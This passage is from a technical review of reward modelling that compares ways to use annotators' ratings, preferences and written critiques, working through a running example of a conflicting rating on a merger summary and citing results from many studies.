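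*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) simulated six kinds of feedback on tasks such as walking and driving. "Descriptive" feedback, which attached a number to a group of similar situations, generally gave the best results, ahead of ratings and comparisons. Because these descriptions contained no text, the result is not evidence for written critiques.

Baur and colleagues went further by fitting one reward function to ratings, comparisons, demonstrations and stop signals at once, with a separate probability formula for each. This beat training a reward model on each kind of feedback and averaging the results. When they added noise to the ratings in two simple grid worlds, a model trained on ratings alone kept 72% and 51% of its performance, while one trained on all four kinds kept all of it. But corrupting the demonstrations cut the combined model's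 performance to between 38% and 50%. A developer with one rating and one critique has less protection against bad feedback, because no third source can show which of the two is wrong.

### What to do with a conflicting record

When there are too many conflicts to examine, the weighted average is a reasonable fallback, provided the developer has measured the errors and removed any general bias. For records that someone can examine, the best action depends on the kind of dispute:

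| The record | What to do | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The critique contains a factual claim that could change the score | Check the claim, and correct the score if the guidelines say how much such a fault counts | Evidence for checking (Huang and colleagues), argument for the correction |
| The critique favours the other response, or the score looks like a slip | Ask the annotator to judge again without showing her the old score | Mostly argument, with indirect evidence from Wu |
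| The dispute is about taste, or about how much a known fault matters | Keep the score | Argument |
| There is nothing to check, and the annotator is unavailable or keeps changing her answer | Discard the record, or give it less weight | Argument |

The developer has to separate factual claims from opinions before checking anything. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) gives opinions a separate label, "unevaluable". When two more people relabelled 50 claims, both of their factual verdicts matched the original ones for 94% of the claims, though they could see the original evidence, which made agreement easier. In a critique of a merger summary, "it gives the wrong year" is a claim to check, while "well organised" is mostly an opinion. If the year turns out to be right, the developer also needs a new rating, because the annotator may have marked the summary down for an error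 that wasn't there.

Reviewing every dispute may not be necessary. Huang and colleagues calculated that reviewing a random three-quarters of the disputes in each round would have brought accuracy to 89.5%, close to the 90.9% from reviewing all of them. Reviewing only a quarter would have brought it to 76.2%.

In *ReportLogic* (2026), when three annotators could not settle which of two reports was better, an experienced researcher adjudicated. The researcher read both reports and the annotators' reasons, then recorded which of the written criteria decided the matter. Those disputes were between annotators, but the same procedure would suit a conflict between one annotator's score and her critique.

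The evidence for asking annotators again is weak. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) found that re-reading was more common among annotators who agreed with each other, which fits the idea that a second look helps. But going back and forth between two responses was more common among those who disagreed, and neither pattern shows causation. Annotators should not see their old score when asked again, because people can come to adopt a choice that someone attributes to them. Wu cites experiments in which secretly swapping people's choices between faces affected which faces they chose later.

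The argument for keeping the score in disputes of taste is that only the annotator has weighed the considerations. This assumes that she has a real preference. If she has none and her rating is a non-attitude, the developer should discard it or give it less weight, as Ghafouri and colleagues recommend.

For the merger summary, the developer would first open the article and confirm that the year is wrong. If the guidelines cap summaries with a wrong date at 3, the rating becomes a 3. If they don't, the 4 should stand, because the annotator found the error and judged it minor.

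## Training on the score, with the critique as a check or an input

A developer can examine one merger summary closely, but most records go into training without anyone checking them. The cautious choice is to keep each annotator's score as the target, since it is the only overall judgment she gave as a number. The developer can still use her critique to decide which records to drop or give less weight, or include it with the response in the reward model's input.

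### What each choice does to one record

Dropping a record and reducing its influence both amount to giving it a weight. For ratings, the squared-error loss becomes

$$L = \sum_i w_i\,(\hat{r}_i - y_i)^2$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of record $i$. A weight of 1 leaves the record as it was, and a weight of 0 drops it. For preference labels, the weight multiplies each pair's Bradley-Terry loss.

The weights can come from an adjudicated sample. A standard rule in statistics makes each weight inversely proportional to the square of the typical error. Suppose ratings in that sample are typically off by 0.8 points when the critique agrees with them and by 1.2 points when it doesn't. Conflicting records should then get a weight of 0.64/1.44, or about 0.44, compared with 1 for the rest.

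Whatever its weight, the merger record still has a target of 4, so the weight matters only when other records pull the prediction elsewhere. Suppose another annotator read an almost identical summary, rated it 2 and wrote, "It gets the year of the merger wrong, so nobody should rely on it." A reward model that reads only the article and the summary has to give both summaries about the same number:

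| Treatment of the record with the 4 | Its loss if the model predicts 3 | Best predictions for the two summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Keep it at full weight | 1 | 3 for both |
| Give it a weight of 0.44 | 0.44 | 2.6 for both |
| Drop it | 0 | 2 for both |
| Keep it, and let the model read both critiques | 1 | 4 for the first, 2 for the second |

Dropping the record has the same effect here as changing its rating to 2. Across a whole dataset, if critiques are generally harsher than ratings, most conflicts will be high ratings with harsh critiques. A developer who drops them all, even without changing any scores, will train the reward model to penalize faults more than the annotators did.

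Weights have a further drawback with preference labels. The Bradley-Terry loss keeps falling as the gap between the two rewards grows, so even a doubtful label with a small weight keeps pushing the gap wider if nothing opposes it. A soft label avoids this. If the developer thinks the label has a probability $p$ of being right, the loss is

$$L = -p\log\sigma(r_A - r_B) - (1-p)\log\sigma(r_B - r_A)$$

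where $A$ is the response the annotator chose. This loss is smallest when the model itself gives $A$ a probability of $p$. With $p = 0.75$, the best gap is 1.1, and widening it further makes the loss worse. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) builds soft labels from several people's choices for the same pair. With only one annotator, a developer could set $p$ lower when her critique conflicts with her label.

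Letting the reward model read the critiques is the only option in the table that fits both ratings, because the critiques show that one annotator cared more about the error than the other. But a reward model trained this way needs a critique of every response it scores. People can't write critiques for the millions of responses that a policy produces in training, so a language model has to write them, and its critiques may not resemble the human ones the reward model learned from. The developer must also remove any mention of the score from the human critiques, as when measuring conflicts.

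### Ratings, preferences and justifications for the same responses

*HelpSteer2-Preference* comes closest to a matched comparison of scores and written reasons. Three to five annotators rated the two responses in each pair on a five-point scale. They then chose the response they preferred and one of three strengths of preference, or marked "neither response is valid". They justified the choice in free text.

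The ratings and preferences mostly agreed. The preference for a pair, scored from −3 to 3, had a correlation of 0.90 with the difference between the two helpfulness ratings. When the ratings were equal, annotators still preferred one response in 45.5% of pairs. These figures are based on averages over several people, so they don't show how consistent any one annotator was.

Wang and colleagues filtered the preferences by the rule they later used for HelpSteer3-Preference. They first removed the 10% of pairs whose three closest labels were not all within 2 points of one another. They then removed the 22% of remaining pairs for which the average of those three labels rounded to zero. This left 7,118 pairs and raised the weighted kappa from 0.49 to 0.88. Because no label could be zero, three labels within 2 points of one another can favour different responses only if each is −1 or 1, and then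 their average rounds to zero. So in every pair that was kept, the three annotators whose labels counted had chosen the same response.

The filter seems to have helped. With it, a reward model trained on both the ratings and the preferences scored 93.7% on RewardBench. The score fell to 92.7% when pairs with widely spread labels were put back, and to 92.3% when the training data also used everyone's labels instead of the closest three.

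All the models below started from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a chatbot that scored 84.0% as a judge before any of this training:

| What the model learned from | RewardBench |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0% |
| Preferences, weighted by strength | 92.7% |
| Ratings, then preferences weighted by strength | 93.7% |
| Written justifications ending in a verdict | 88.1% |
| The same format with only the verdict | 90.0% |

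The combined model first learned to predict ratings and then trained on annotators' own preferences. When Wang and colleagues replaced those preferences with ones calculated from the ratings, accuracy stayed at about 93%, which suggests that the annotators' preferences contained information the ratings lacked. The evidence is weak, because a gain of 0.7 points is not much larger than the sampling error of roughly half a point for one such score.

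The justification model read both responses, wrote an explanation in the annotators' style and ended with a verdict such as "@Response 1 is better than @Response 2". Part of its deficit comes from this format. A model that gave only the verdict scored 90.0%, compared with 91.5% for a plain Bradley-Terry model, which also ignores preference strength. Wang and colleagues suspect that comparing two responses in one step is harder than scoring each one. Writing the justifications lowered the score by a further 1.9 points, which they attribute to the model being better at working out why one response is better on its own than by following what people wrote.

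The results by category support a narrower conclusion:

| RewardBench category | Verdict only | With justifications |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Chat-Hard | 80.0% | 82.2% |
| Safety | 93.1% | 90.9% |
| Reasoning (mathematics and code) | 90.9% | 84.9% |

Most of the loss came from mathematics and code. Chat-Hard compares good answers with better ones, and the researchers consider it closest to their training data. The model with justifications did slightly better there, but with only 456 items, the difference could be due to chance. Training on up to three people's justifications per pair instead of one raised Chat-Hard accuracy from 71.7% to 82.2%. Justifications of ordinary chat answers may help a model judge chat while making it worse at judging code.

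Wang and colleagues caution that a larger or more structured dataset might lead to a different conclusion, since they had only about 6,600 tasks and gave annotators little guidance on how to write. They also tested only one base model, on a benchmark where the top score had reached 94.1% by October 2024. Their justification model learned by imitating human text, whereas newer methods such as Li and colleagues' EnGRICH reward a model for making the points that people made.

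Wang and colleagues split each justification into a statement of preference and an elaboration, and dropped the 7.6% that didn't state a preference. They considered having a language model rewrite these, or adding a statement based on the annotator's label, but decided that the extra data wasn't worth the risk of invented or contradictory text. When they needed one justification per pair, they chose at random among those written by annotators whose label matched the overall preference.

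None of these steps checks whether a justification supports its annotator's label, and one could even hide a contradiction. In 27.5% of justifications, the statement of preference appeared in both the first and last sentences, and the researchers deleted the last one. If an annotator preferred the first response at the start but the second by the end, this deletion would make her justification look consistent. Nobody knows how much of the 1.9-point loss came from justifications that contradicted their labels.

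### Critiques written by a model

Ye, Greenlee-Scott and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques*, tested critiques as an input. They had 5,000 pairs of chatbot responses, each with one annotator's preference label. A language model wrote a short critique of each response without seeing the other response or the label. The researchers attached the critique to the response, and the reward model read both before giving its number. The loss for one pair was

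$$L = -\log\sigma\big(r(x, y_+ : c_+) - r(x, y_- : c_-) - m\big)$$

Here $y_+$ is the response the annotator chose, $y_-$ is the other one, $c_+$ and $c_-$ are the critiques of these responses, and the margin $m$ is larger for stronger preferences. The human label is still the target. The same language model wrote critiques for the training and test responses, so the reward model saw the same kind of text in both.

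The benefit depended on who wrote the critiques and on which model read them. Ye and colleagues compared six critique writers. For the two reward models that started from base models with no preference training, critiques by GPT-4 Turbo raised average RewardBench scores by 16 and 14 points, while those by Command R+, a weaker model, raised them by 10 and 6. Critiques by LLaMA2-7B-Chat, a small chatbot, lowered the smaller reward model's accuracy from 55% to 43% on reasoning and from 60% to 39% on safety.

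Critiques did not clearly improve a third starting model, Command R, which had already learned from a large amount of preference data. Critiques from GPT-4 Turbo raised its Chat Hard accuracy from 74% to 82% but lowered its reasoning accuracy from 90% to 87%. Critiques from each of the other five writers lowered its average accuracy.

Ye and colleagues also estimated how many preference pairs a critique can replace. Training on 5,000 pairs with critiques by Command R+ worked about as well as training on 90,000 pairs without critiques. With critiques by GPT-4 Turbo, 5,000 pairs did better than 200,000 without, which is the basis for the paper's claim that a good critique is worth about 40 preference pairs. The advantage shrank as the number of pairs grew, and at 200,000 pairs, models trained with and without Command R+'s critiques performed about equally well.

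These gains look large partly because the comparison models were poor. On ordinary chat, the reward models trained on 5,000 plain pairs picked the better response 20% to 39% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models*, repeated the method with a 70-billion-parameter model and different training data. Their model scored 87.3% on RewardBench, while a standard reward model trained on the same pairs scored 86.4%.

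It's also unclear whether the reward model benefits from the reasons in a critique or just adopts a stronger model's opinion. To test this, Ye and colleagues asked Command R+ to rate the responses directly. Its accuracy on reasoning was only 7%, much lower than that of the reward models that read its critiques. But many of its errors were ties, which counted as wrong, so this figure may understate how well it could identify the best response.

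Because a model wrote these critiques, they cannot show why an annotator gave a rating. GPT-4 Turbo might well point out the wrong year in the merger summary, but it would do so whether or not the annotator had noticed the error. If its critique conflicts with her rating of 4, the developer learns only that the two disagree. Ye and colleagues trained on a few human critiques early in the project and report slightly better accuracy than with GPT-4 Turbo's, but they give no figures.

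In Yu and colleagues' own method, Critic-RM, the reward model writes a critique of each response and then uses it to score the response. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct first wrote ten critiques of each response in the training data, each with a score from 1 to 10. The researchers kept a pair of responses only if the one labelled as preferred also had the higher average score. They then selected the best critiques and trained the reward model to write similar ones. The strongest version scored 90.5% on RewardBench, 4.1 points more than the standard reward model. Without the filter, accuracy fell, especially on Chat-Hard.

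Critic-RM uses the label to check the critiques, but its filter removes the whole pair, including the label. If an annotator saw an error that the model missed in all ten critiques, the model would probably score the faulty response too highly, and the filter would then discard a label that could have taught the reward model something new.

### Using conflicts to clean the data

Critiques are most useful for finding systematic recording errors. Argilla, a company that makes data-labelling software, found the UltraFeedback bug when it sorted the responses by rating and saw that some with a 10, the highest possible rating, had very negative critiques. It soon found hundreds of such records and eventually narrowed the problem down to about 2,000. A language model had written both the ratings and the critiques in this dataset, but the same search would work on human data. Argilla also found that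 using the dataset's separate ratings for individual aspects was a better remedy than deleting the records.

No published study seems to have tested what happens when a developer drops human records because the annotator's critique conflicts with her own score. The nearest evidence comes from filters that compare her label with someone else's opinion. Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, compared 13 ways of cleaning preference data. Several of them treated a label as doubtful if a language model or a group of reward models preferred the other response. The researchers then either dropped the pair or flipped its label, and trained an 8-billion-parameter chatbot directly on the result. A separate reward model scored the chatbot's answers, with higher numbers being better:

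| Cleaning method | Anthropic-HH | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| Drop if GPT-4o disagrees | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| Flip if GPT-4o disagrees | 5.77 | 3.99 | 5.75 | 5.30 |
| Drop if most of six reward models disagree | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Flip if most of six reward models disagree | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |

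Dropping worked better than flipping in every comparison here, and a majority vote worked better than a single judge. Relying on a single judge did more harm than good on HelpSteer2, whose labels already combine several people's ratings. A developer who has one language model look for conflicts is also relying on a single judge. The vote's advantage may be somewhat inflated, because a reward model is likely to give higher scores to answers from a chatbot whose training data other reward models had approved. But GPT-4o also judged the answers, and in 75% of comparisons on HelpSteer2 it rated the chatbot trained after the vote at least as good as the one trained on all the data.

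Yeh and Li examined 50 of the HelpSteer2 pairs that the vote had flagged and found that many had a poor prompt, such as a bare greeting or a vague question, a problem that flipping the label cannot fix. Some of the other flagged pairs had correct labels, and flipping made them wrong.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) flipped disputed labels on a large scale and reports that people mostly agreed with the new ones. When older reward models chose which labels to flip, however, people agreed with only 57% to 61% of the flips. Relying on those models would therefore mislabel about two in five of the flipped pairs.

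How much to remove is also uncertain. Yeh and Li recommend 20% to 30% for methods that need a fixed proportion, but one of the two methods they tested lowered the average reward on UltraFeedback at every proportion from 10% to 40%. They could not measure how many good labels each filter had removed, because nobody knew which labels were right. A developer can instead corrupt some labels on purpose and check which of those the filter removes.

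### What the filter removes

Dropping conflicts is risky mainly because they are not a random sample of the data. A score and a critique are most likely to diverge when a response has both real merits and real faults, as the merger summary does. A policy in training will produce many of these hard cases, because language models often write fluent answers with one wrong fact. A reward model trained without such cases has to predict how people would judge them from easier ones.

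Developers routinely remove disputed data. *Omni-Reward* (2025), a dataset and benchmark for reward models, dropped 15% of its samples because annotators could not agree on the better output. The two filters in *HelpSteer2-Preference* together removed about 30% of the pairs. The RewardBench score improved after this filtering, but every item in that benchmark has a definite right answer, so a reward model could do well on it and still be unreliable on the kinds of pairs that the filters removed.

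Filtering can also remove most of what a particular group of annotators contributed. Ratings and critiques will conflict more often for people who write bluntly or rate generously, and may also do so for people writing in a second language, whose words are easy to misjudge. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) shows how valuable such data can be. To train a reward model for a minority group, it keeps only the pairs on which the group's labels disagree with a general reward model, between a third and a half of the data. A filter that trusted the general model would delete those pairs.

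There is some evidence against this worry. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained almost none of the differences in how consistently annotators rated harm, so removing the inconsistent ones would not necessarily silence one group. But they compared each person's ratings with one another, and writing habits may depend more on language and background. In PRISM, the median annotator gave clearly different ratings to more than half of the near-identical pairs they judged, so a strict rule would exclude many ordinary people.

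Some reward models can learn from disagreement between annotators instead of avoiding it. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that reward models with a single output give similar rewards to pairs that annotators agree on and pairs that divide them. Models that predict a distribution of judgments could distinguish the two. These distributional models need labels from several annotators for each pair, which many datasets lack.

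With one annotator per record, a developer should drop a record only when the score looks like a recording error, and give other conflicts a lower weight. Subtracting each annotator's usual gap between the rating and the score implied by the critique, before applying the weights, keeps people from losing influence just because they write harshly. The developer can then compare how much weight each annotator, language and topic has lost. The developer should also keep a random sample of the conflicts out of training and send it to adjudication, because only testing the reward model on such cases can show how it handles them.

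## Training on the critique

A developer who doubts the 4 on the merger summary can set it aside and train on what the annotator wrote. Sometimes the only feedback is text, such as a complaint typed to a chatbot. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026), orders the training methods by how much of each critique they keep, from those that train on the full text to those that reduce it to one number. With every method, someone or something still has to decide how much a wrong year matters compared with clear prose. Where that decision happens depends on the method, and for some conflicts it hardly affects what the policy learns.

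### Turning remarks into numbers

The most direct method gives each remark a score and uses many of these scores to infer what the person values. Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, tested it with a game in which 104 pairs, each with a learner and a teacher, played ten rounds. In each round, the learner had eight seconds to steer a robot around a screen and collect coloured shapes worth between −10 and 10 points each. Only the teacher could see what the shapes were worth. After each round, the teacher sent the learner messages in any words they liked.

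Sumers and colleagues then wrote a program to interpret such messages. It splits each message at the punctuation marks and gives each piece a sentiment score, using a tool that looks up how positive or negative the words are. Next it works out what the piece refers to. "Good job" refers to everything the learner has just collected, "Top left would have been better" to the shapes in that corner, and "I think Yellow is bad" to one colour. Finally, a regression finds the values that best explain the sentiment:

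$$\zeta = f_1 w_1 + f_2 w_2 + \dots + f_K w_K + \text{noise}$$

Here $\zeta$ is the sentiment score, $f_k$ is how much of the remark concerns feature $k$, and $w_k$ is how much the teacher values that feature.

The "literal" learner uses only this procedure. The "pragmatic" learner adds two assumptions about what people leave out. If a remark has neutral sentiment, such as "pink circles", it counts as a recommendation, and if the teacher doesn't mention a feature, its value goes down. A third learner is a small neural network that predicts the values directly, after training on messages from the human pairs. Another 148 people then each taught one of these programs:

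| Learner | Average share of the highest possible score |
|---|---|
| Literal | 34.7% |
| Neural network | 35.0% |
| Pragmatic | 42.8% |
| Human | 44.3% |

The human learners had an advantage because they could see their own score after each round. The pragmatic learner beat the literal one by about 8 points (95% confidence interval: 3 to 13), so making assumptions about what people leave out helped in this game.

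The merger critique would split at its comma into two remarks, "Clear and well organised" and one containing both faults. Suppose the sentiment tool scores the first remark +12 and the second −10. With the settings Sumers and colleagues used, the regression assigns about +11.5 each to clarity and organisation, and about −9.6 each to a wrong date and a missing fact. The summary's total is +3.8. If the tool had scored the second remark −15, the total would be −5.8, so the same critique can make the summary count as good or bad depending on the tool's scores.

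Sentiment is also a poor measure of severity. The critique "It gives 1998 as the year of the merger" may describe the same mistake without any negative words, and the pragmatic learner would score it as praise.

A language model would avoid most errors of that kind, but it still has to pick a number. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), Claude Opus 4.1 wrote a detailed assessment of each short story and then scored it out of 100. When it graded the same story repeatedly, its scores had a standard deviation of 4 to 5 points, or about a fifth of a step on a scale of 1 to 5. This small spread is reassuring, but it shows only that the model is consistent, and a model that always treated wrong dates as trivial would be just as consistent.

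Remarks that people make while using a chatbot are harder to work with, because someone has to find them first. For *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024) checked 223 conversations by hand and found 101 pieces of feedback in 77 of them, such as rephrased requests or complaints about errors. A language model searching the same conversations flagged 134 remarks, but only 58 of these were among the 101. It never confused praise with complaint in those 58, so locating the feedback was the harder part.

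Don-Yehiya and colleagues still found the results useful. They ran the search on a much larger collection and trained three models on about 8,400 answers that users had apparently praised. An annotator preferred the trained models' answers to the original models' in 69% to 81.5% of comparisons. But the original models had no chat training, so part of the gain may have come just from seeing ordinary chatbot answers.

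### Rewarding parts of a response

If the policy gets one reward for a whole summary, training has to work out which words earned it. Annotators can make this easier by marking where the faults are. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, asked them to mark three kinds of fault in answers to factual questions: irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text; wrong or unverifiable facts; and missing information. The researchers trained a separate reward model for each kind. The first judges every clause, the second every sentence and the third the whole answer. The total reward is

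$$R = w_1 \sum_j R_1(\text{clause } j) + w_2 \sum_j R_2(\text{sentence } j) + w_3 R_3(\text{answer})$$

minus the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model. $R_1$ and $R_2$ are +1 for a segment without an error and −1 for a segment with one. Wu and colleagues chose the weights, which were normally 0.3, 0.5 and 0.3. The policy receives each part of the reward at the end of the clause or sentence that earned it.

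Specific faults were easier to learn than overall quality. The reward model for missing information picked the more complete of two answers 70.9% of the time, while a model trained on overall preferences from the same group of workers picked the preferred answer 57.2% of the time. Both kinds of annotation took about six minutes per question.

The trained policies differed less. When people compared overall quality on 200 questions, they preferred the policy trained on marked faults on 61 and the one trained on preferences on 49, with ties on the rest. That difference could easily be chance. The evidence is stronger for completeness, where the policy trained on marked faults won 39 comparisons and lost 19. It also made fewer errors of the other two kinds.

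Another experiment by Wu and colleagues tested only the effect of where rewards are placed. An automatic detector scored how toxic a model's text was. One policy received this score as its reward at the end of each text, while the other received the change in the score after every sentence. These changes add up to the same total. The most toxic of four outputs per prompt averaged 0.130 for the first policy and 0.081 for the second, on a scale from 0 to 1. Both policies were trained with the same detector, so the improvement came from rewards that indicated where the toxic text was.

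Suppose the merger summary has four sentences of one clause each, one of which gets the year wrong. With the usual weights, relevance contributes 1.2 and factual accuracy 1.0. If the missing job losses make $R_3$ equal to −1, the total is 1.9. A correct and complete version, with $R_3$ equal to +1, would get 3.5, so the wrong year lowers the total by 1.0 and the missing job losses lower it by 0.6. The developer's weights determine these reductions, which would be the same whether the annotator thought the errors trivial or disastrous. Length also affects the total, since two extra correct, relevant sentences would add 1.6, more than making up for the wrong year.

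Wu and colleagues showed how much changing the weights can alter a policy, even when the annotations stay the same. When they lowered the weight on relevance from 0.4 to 0.2, answers became 46% longer. The share of sentences that the reward model classified as factually correct rose from 76% to 86%, but the share of clauses it classified as relevant fell from 64% to 43%. They present this as a way to suit different users, which is reasonable if the developer knows what those users want. But someone who wants to recover what the annotators wanted cannot determine the right weights from their annotations.

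#### From free text to spans

Most annotators write sentences and don't mark errors, so someone has to connect each remark to the words it describes. *Text2Grad* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) automated this step. The language model GPT-4o read each response, wrote a critique, and quoted the phrases it had praised or criticised. A smaller model learned to produce both the critique and the quotations. During policy training, every token (a word or part of a word) in a praised phrase received a reward of +1, every token in a criticised phrase −1, and all other tokens 0.

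Three annotators examined 100 samples from each task and accepted the critiques and marked phrases in 94% of cases for code, 86% for summaries and 82% for open-ended questions. In a stricter comparison on the open-ended questions, only 46% of the tokens that the smaller model marked as bad were also bad according to GPT-4o, and the smaller model found only 22% of GPT-4o's bad tokens. Wang and colleagues argue that missing a bad token does little harm, because the policy learns nothing from it, whereas a wrong mark pushes the policy in the wrong direction. By that argument, the 46% figure is worrying, because more than half of the tokens marked as bad may have been marked wrongly.

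The policies still improved. The first row below is reinforcement learning with one reward per response:

| Reward | Summaries (ROUGE-L) | Code (problems solved) | Open-ended questions (AlpacaEval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One score per response | 0.262 | 62.5% | 32.4 |
| Marked phrases, without a critique first | 0.275 | 59.2% | 28.6 |
| Marked phrases, after a critique | 0.291 | 66.1% | 34.7 |

Marking phrases helped on all three tasks only when GPT-4o had first explained what was good or bad. Some of the improvement may come from GPT-4o's judgment, because the single-score policies for summaries and open-ended questions learned from labels already in the datasets. But on the summaries, a version of Text2Grad that used human feedback scored 0.286 on ROUGE-L, almost as high as the version with GPT-4o's critiques. This is evidence that the method can work with human text. It is weaker evidence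 about factual accuracy, because ROUGE-L measures how closely the wording matches a human-written summary, and a wrong year barely changes the score.

In the merger summary, the wrong year would get −1, giving the policy a penalty exactly where the mistake is. The summary has no words about the job losses to mark, so Text2Grad cannot penalise the omission in the same way. Wu and colleagues avoid this problem by judging completeness over the whole answer.

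Longer spans also count for more. If the model marks an eight-token phrase as clear writing and a one-token year as an error, the phrase earns +8 and the year loses 1, so the summary nets +7. The developer could divide each reward by the length of its phrase, but that would also be a decision about severity, since every remark would then count equally.

### Revising the response

A developer can have a model fix the summary and train on the result, rather than score the summary. Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, did this with 5,000 Reddit posts. An instruction-following version of GPT-3 summarised each post, and an annotator described the summary's most important shortcoming. The same model then wrote five revisions based on the critique. The researchers asked the model whether each revision was an improvement that used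 the feedback, and kept the one with the highest probability of "Yes". They then trained the original GPT-3 to write the chosen revision from the post alone.

People then compared the resulting summaries with ones written by humans:

| Source of the summaries | Preferred to the human summary |
|---|---|
| The instruction-following model | 22.5% |
| GPT-3 trained on that model's first drafts | 27.3% |
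| GPT-3 trained on human summaries | 28.9% |
| GPT-3 trained on revisions | 31.3% |
| GPT-3 trained on revisions, with the best of 64 chosen by a reward model | 50.8% |

The reward model in the last row was trained on preference labels from the same annotators. Using it to choose the best of 64 summaries from the instruction-following model, which wasn't trained on the critiques, beat every method that used only fine-tuning. Preference labels therefore helped more than critiques here, although generating 64 summaries for each post takes a lot of compute. Combining the two worked best, which suggests that each contributed something the other lacked. The 50.8% comes from a separate round of judging with different summaries, so the exact gap between it and the other figures is uncertain. We can't tell from the data whether critiques and labels conflicted, because annotators compared two summaries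 and critiqued a third.

It's also worth asking how much the critiques themselves contributed:

| Revision | Preferred to the first draft | Fixed the annotator's main point |
|---|---|---|
| Without seeing the critique | 59.4% | 30.8% |
| With the critique | 63.9% | 49.6% |
| With the critique, best of five | 69.1% | 57.4% |

About half of the improvement over a coin toss came from simply asking the model to revise. Even among the selected revisions, about 43% left the main fault unfixed. Scheurer and colleagues used much weaker models than today's, so a developer repeating this now would probably get far better revisions.

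The selection step brings back a score, because a model's probability of "Yes" determines which revision becomes the training target. The revisions selected this way beat randomly chosen ones only 56% of the time, whereas the longest revisions won 65% of the time. A developer who noticed this might select by length instead, and the policy would then learn to write long summaries regardless of what the critiques said.

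Unlike the other methods, revision lets the developer train on the merger summary without settling whether to believe the rating or the critique, if they differ only about severity. A version with the right year is better whether the original deserved a 4 or a 2. The model needs the article to correct the year, because the critique doesn't give the right one. The revision may also leave out the job losses, since Scheurer and colleagues' form would have asked the annotator for only one shortcoming. If one revision fixes the year but muddles the explanation, while another adds the job losses but keeps the wrong year, the selector has to weigh the same faults and merits that the annotator did.

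#### Revisions in reinforcement learning

Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, developed this idea for reinforcement learning. Their policy answers a question, receives a critique and tries again. Ordinary training on both attempts improved the second answers but barely helped the first ones, which is a problem because users rarely supply a critique before seeing an answer. The researchers instead train the policy to give the second answer straight away, weighting each one by

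$$A = R(x, y_1) - \bar{R}(x, y_0)$$

where $R(x, y_1)$ is the reward for the revised answer and $\bar{R}(x, y_0)$ is the average reward for first attempts at the same question. Comparing revisions with one another would seem more natural. But if the critiques are so helpful that every revision is right, the differences between them are zero and the policy learns nothing. Comparing them with the first attempts avoids this.

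Song and colleagues show that training only on good revisions, as Scheurer and colleagues did, is a special case of their first method in which a good revision counts 1 and a bad one 0. This special case worked less well in their experiments because the policy learned nothing from bad revisions. In their second method, the policy learns to predict the critique of its own answer. Both of their methods beat training on rewards alone on puzzles, competition mathematics and creative writing, though a judge model wrote the critiques.

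The score is explicit here, but it has a limited effect when the rating and critique conflict. Suppose the developer converts ratings of 1 to 5 into rewards of 0 to 1, all first attempts resemble the merger summary, and the revised version deserves a 5. If the original deserved a 4, the revision gets a weight of 0.25. If it deserved a 2, the weight is 0.75. Believing the critique therefore makes the policy learn three times as strongly from this revision, but in the same direction.

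*Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the policy's other attempts at the same task as well as the critique. One of those attempts might include the job losses even if no annotator had noticed they were missing.

### Asking for a response that would earn praise

Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* that developers can do without the score. They point out that different critiques can be reduced to the same score, and that it is often unclear what score a mixed critique should get. Their feedback-conditional policy learns to write a response from a prompt and the critique that the response received. From the merger record, it would learn to write this summary when given the article and the critique "Clear and well organised, but it gives the wrong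 year..." Later, the developer puts a favourable critique in front of the prompt, and the policy writes the kind of response that would receive it.

Bayes' rule describes what the policy learns:

$$\pi(y \mid x, c) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\; p(c \mid x, y)$$

The probability of a response $y$, given a prompt $x$ and a critique $c$, is proportional to how often the original model writes that response multiplied by how often the response gets that critique. For example, suppose the original model writes three kinds of merger summary:

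| Summary | How often the model writes it | Chance that the critique is "Clear and accurate" | Share after asking for that critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear and accurate | 10% | 80% | 47% |
| Clear, with the wrong year | 60% | 10% | 35% |
| Accurate but muddled | 30% | 10% | 18% |

After this first stage, Luo and colleagues continue training in rounds. In each round, the policy generates answers conditioned on favourable critiques, a judge writes a new critique of each answer, and the policy trains on those new critiques.

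They compared this with score-based training on mathematics problems, starting from a model with 7 billion parameters that averaged 27.0% on five benchmarks. GPT-5-nano supplied both the critiques and the scores, which makes the comparison fairer than most. After the first stage, the critique-trained policy reached 28.8%, compared with 30.4% for one trained only on correct answers. After the later rounds, it reached 38.7%, and the best score-based method reached 38.4%. On general reasoning, the critique-trained policy reached 47.8% and the score-based method 47.5%. These final differences are too small to favour either method, but they show that critiques can work about as well as scores from the same judge.

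The policy also followed the critiques it was given. On one benchmark, it solved 68.5% of problems when asked for an answer that would earn full praise and 17.1% when asked for one that would earn a completely negative critique. Average accuracy was 35.3% with critiques in the style of a professional reviewer and 32.8% with critiques in the style of ordinary users. Training a model to write these short critiques, which resembles training it to imitate justifications, resulted in an accuracy of only 9.1%.

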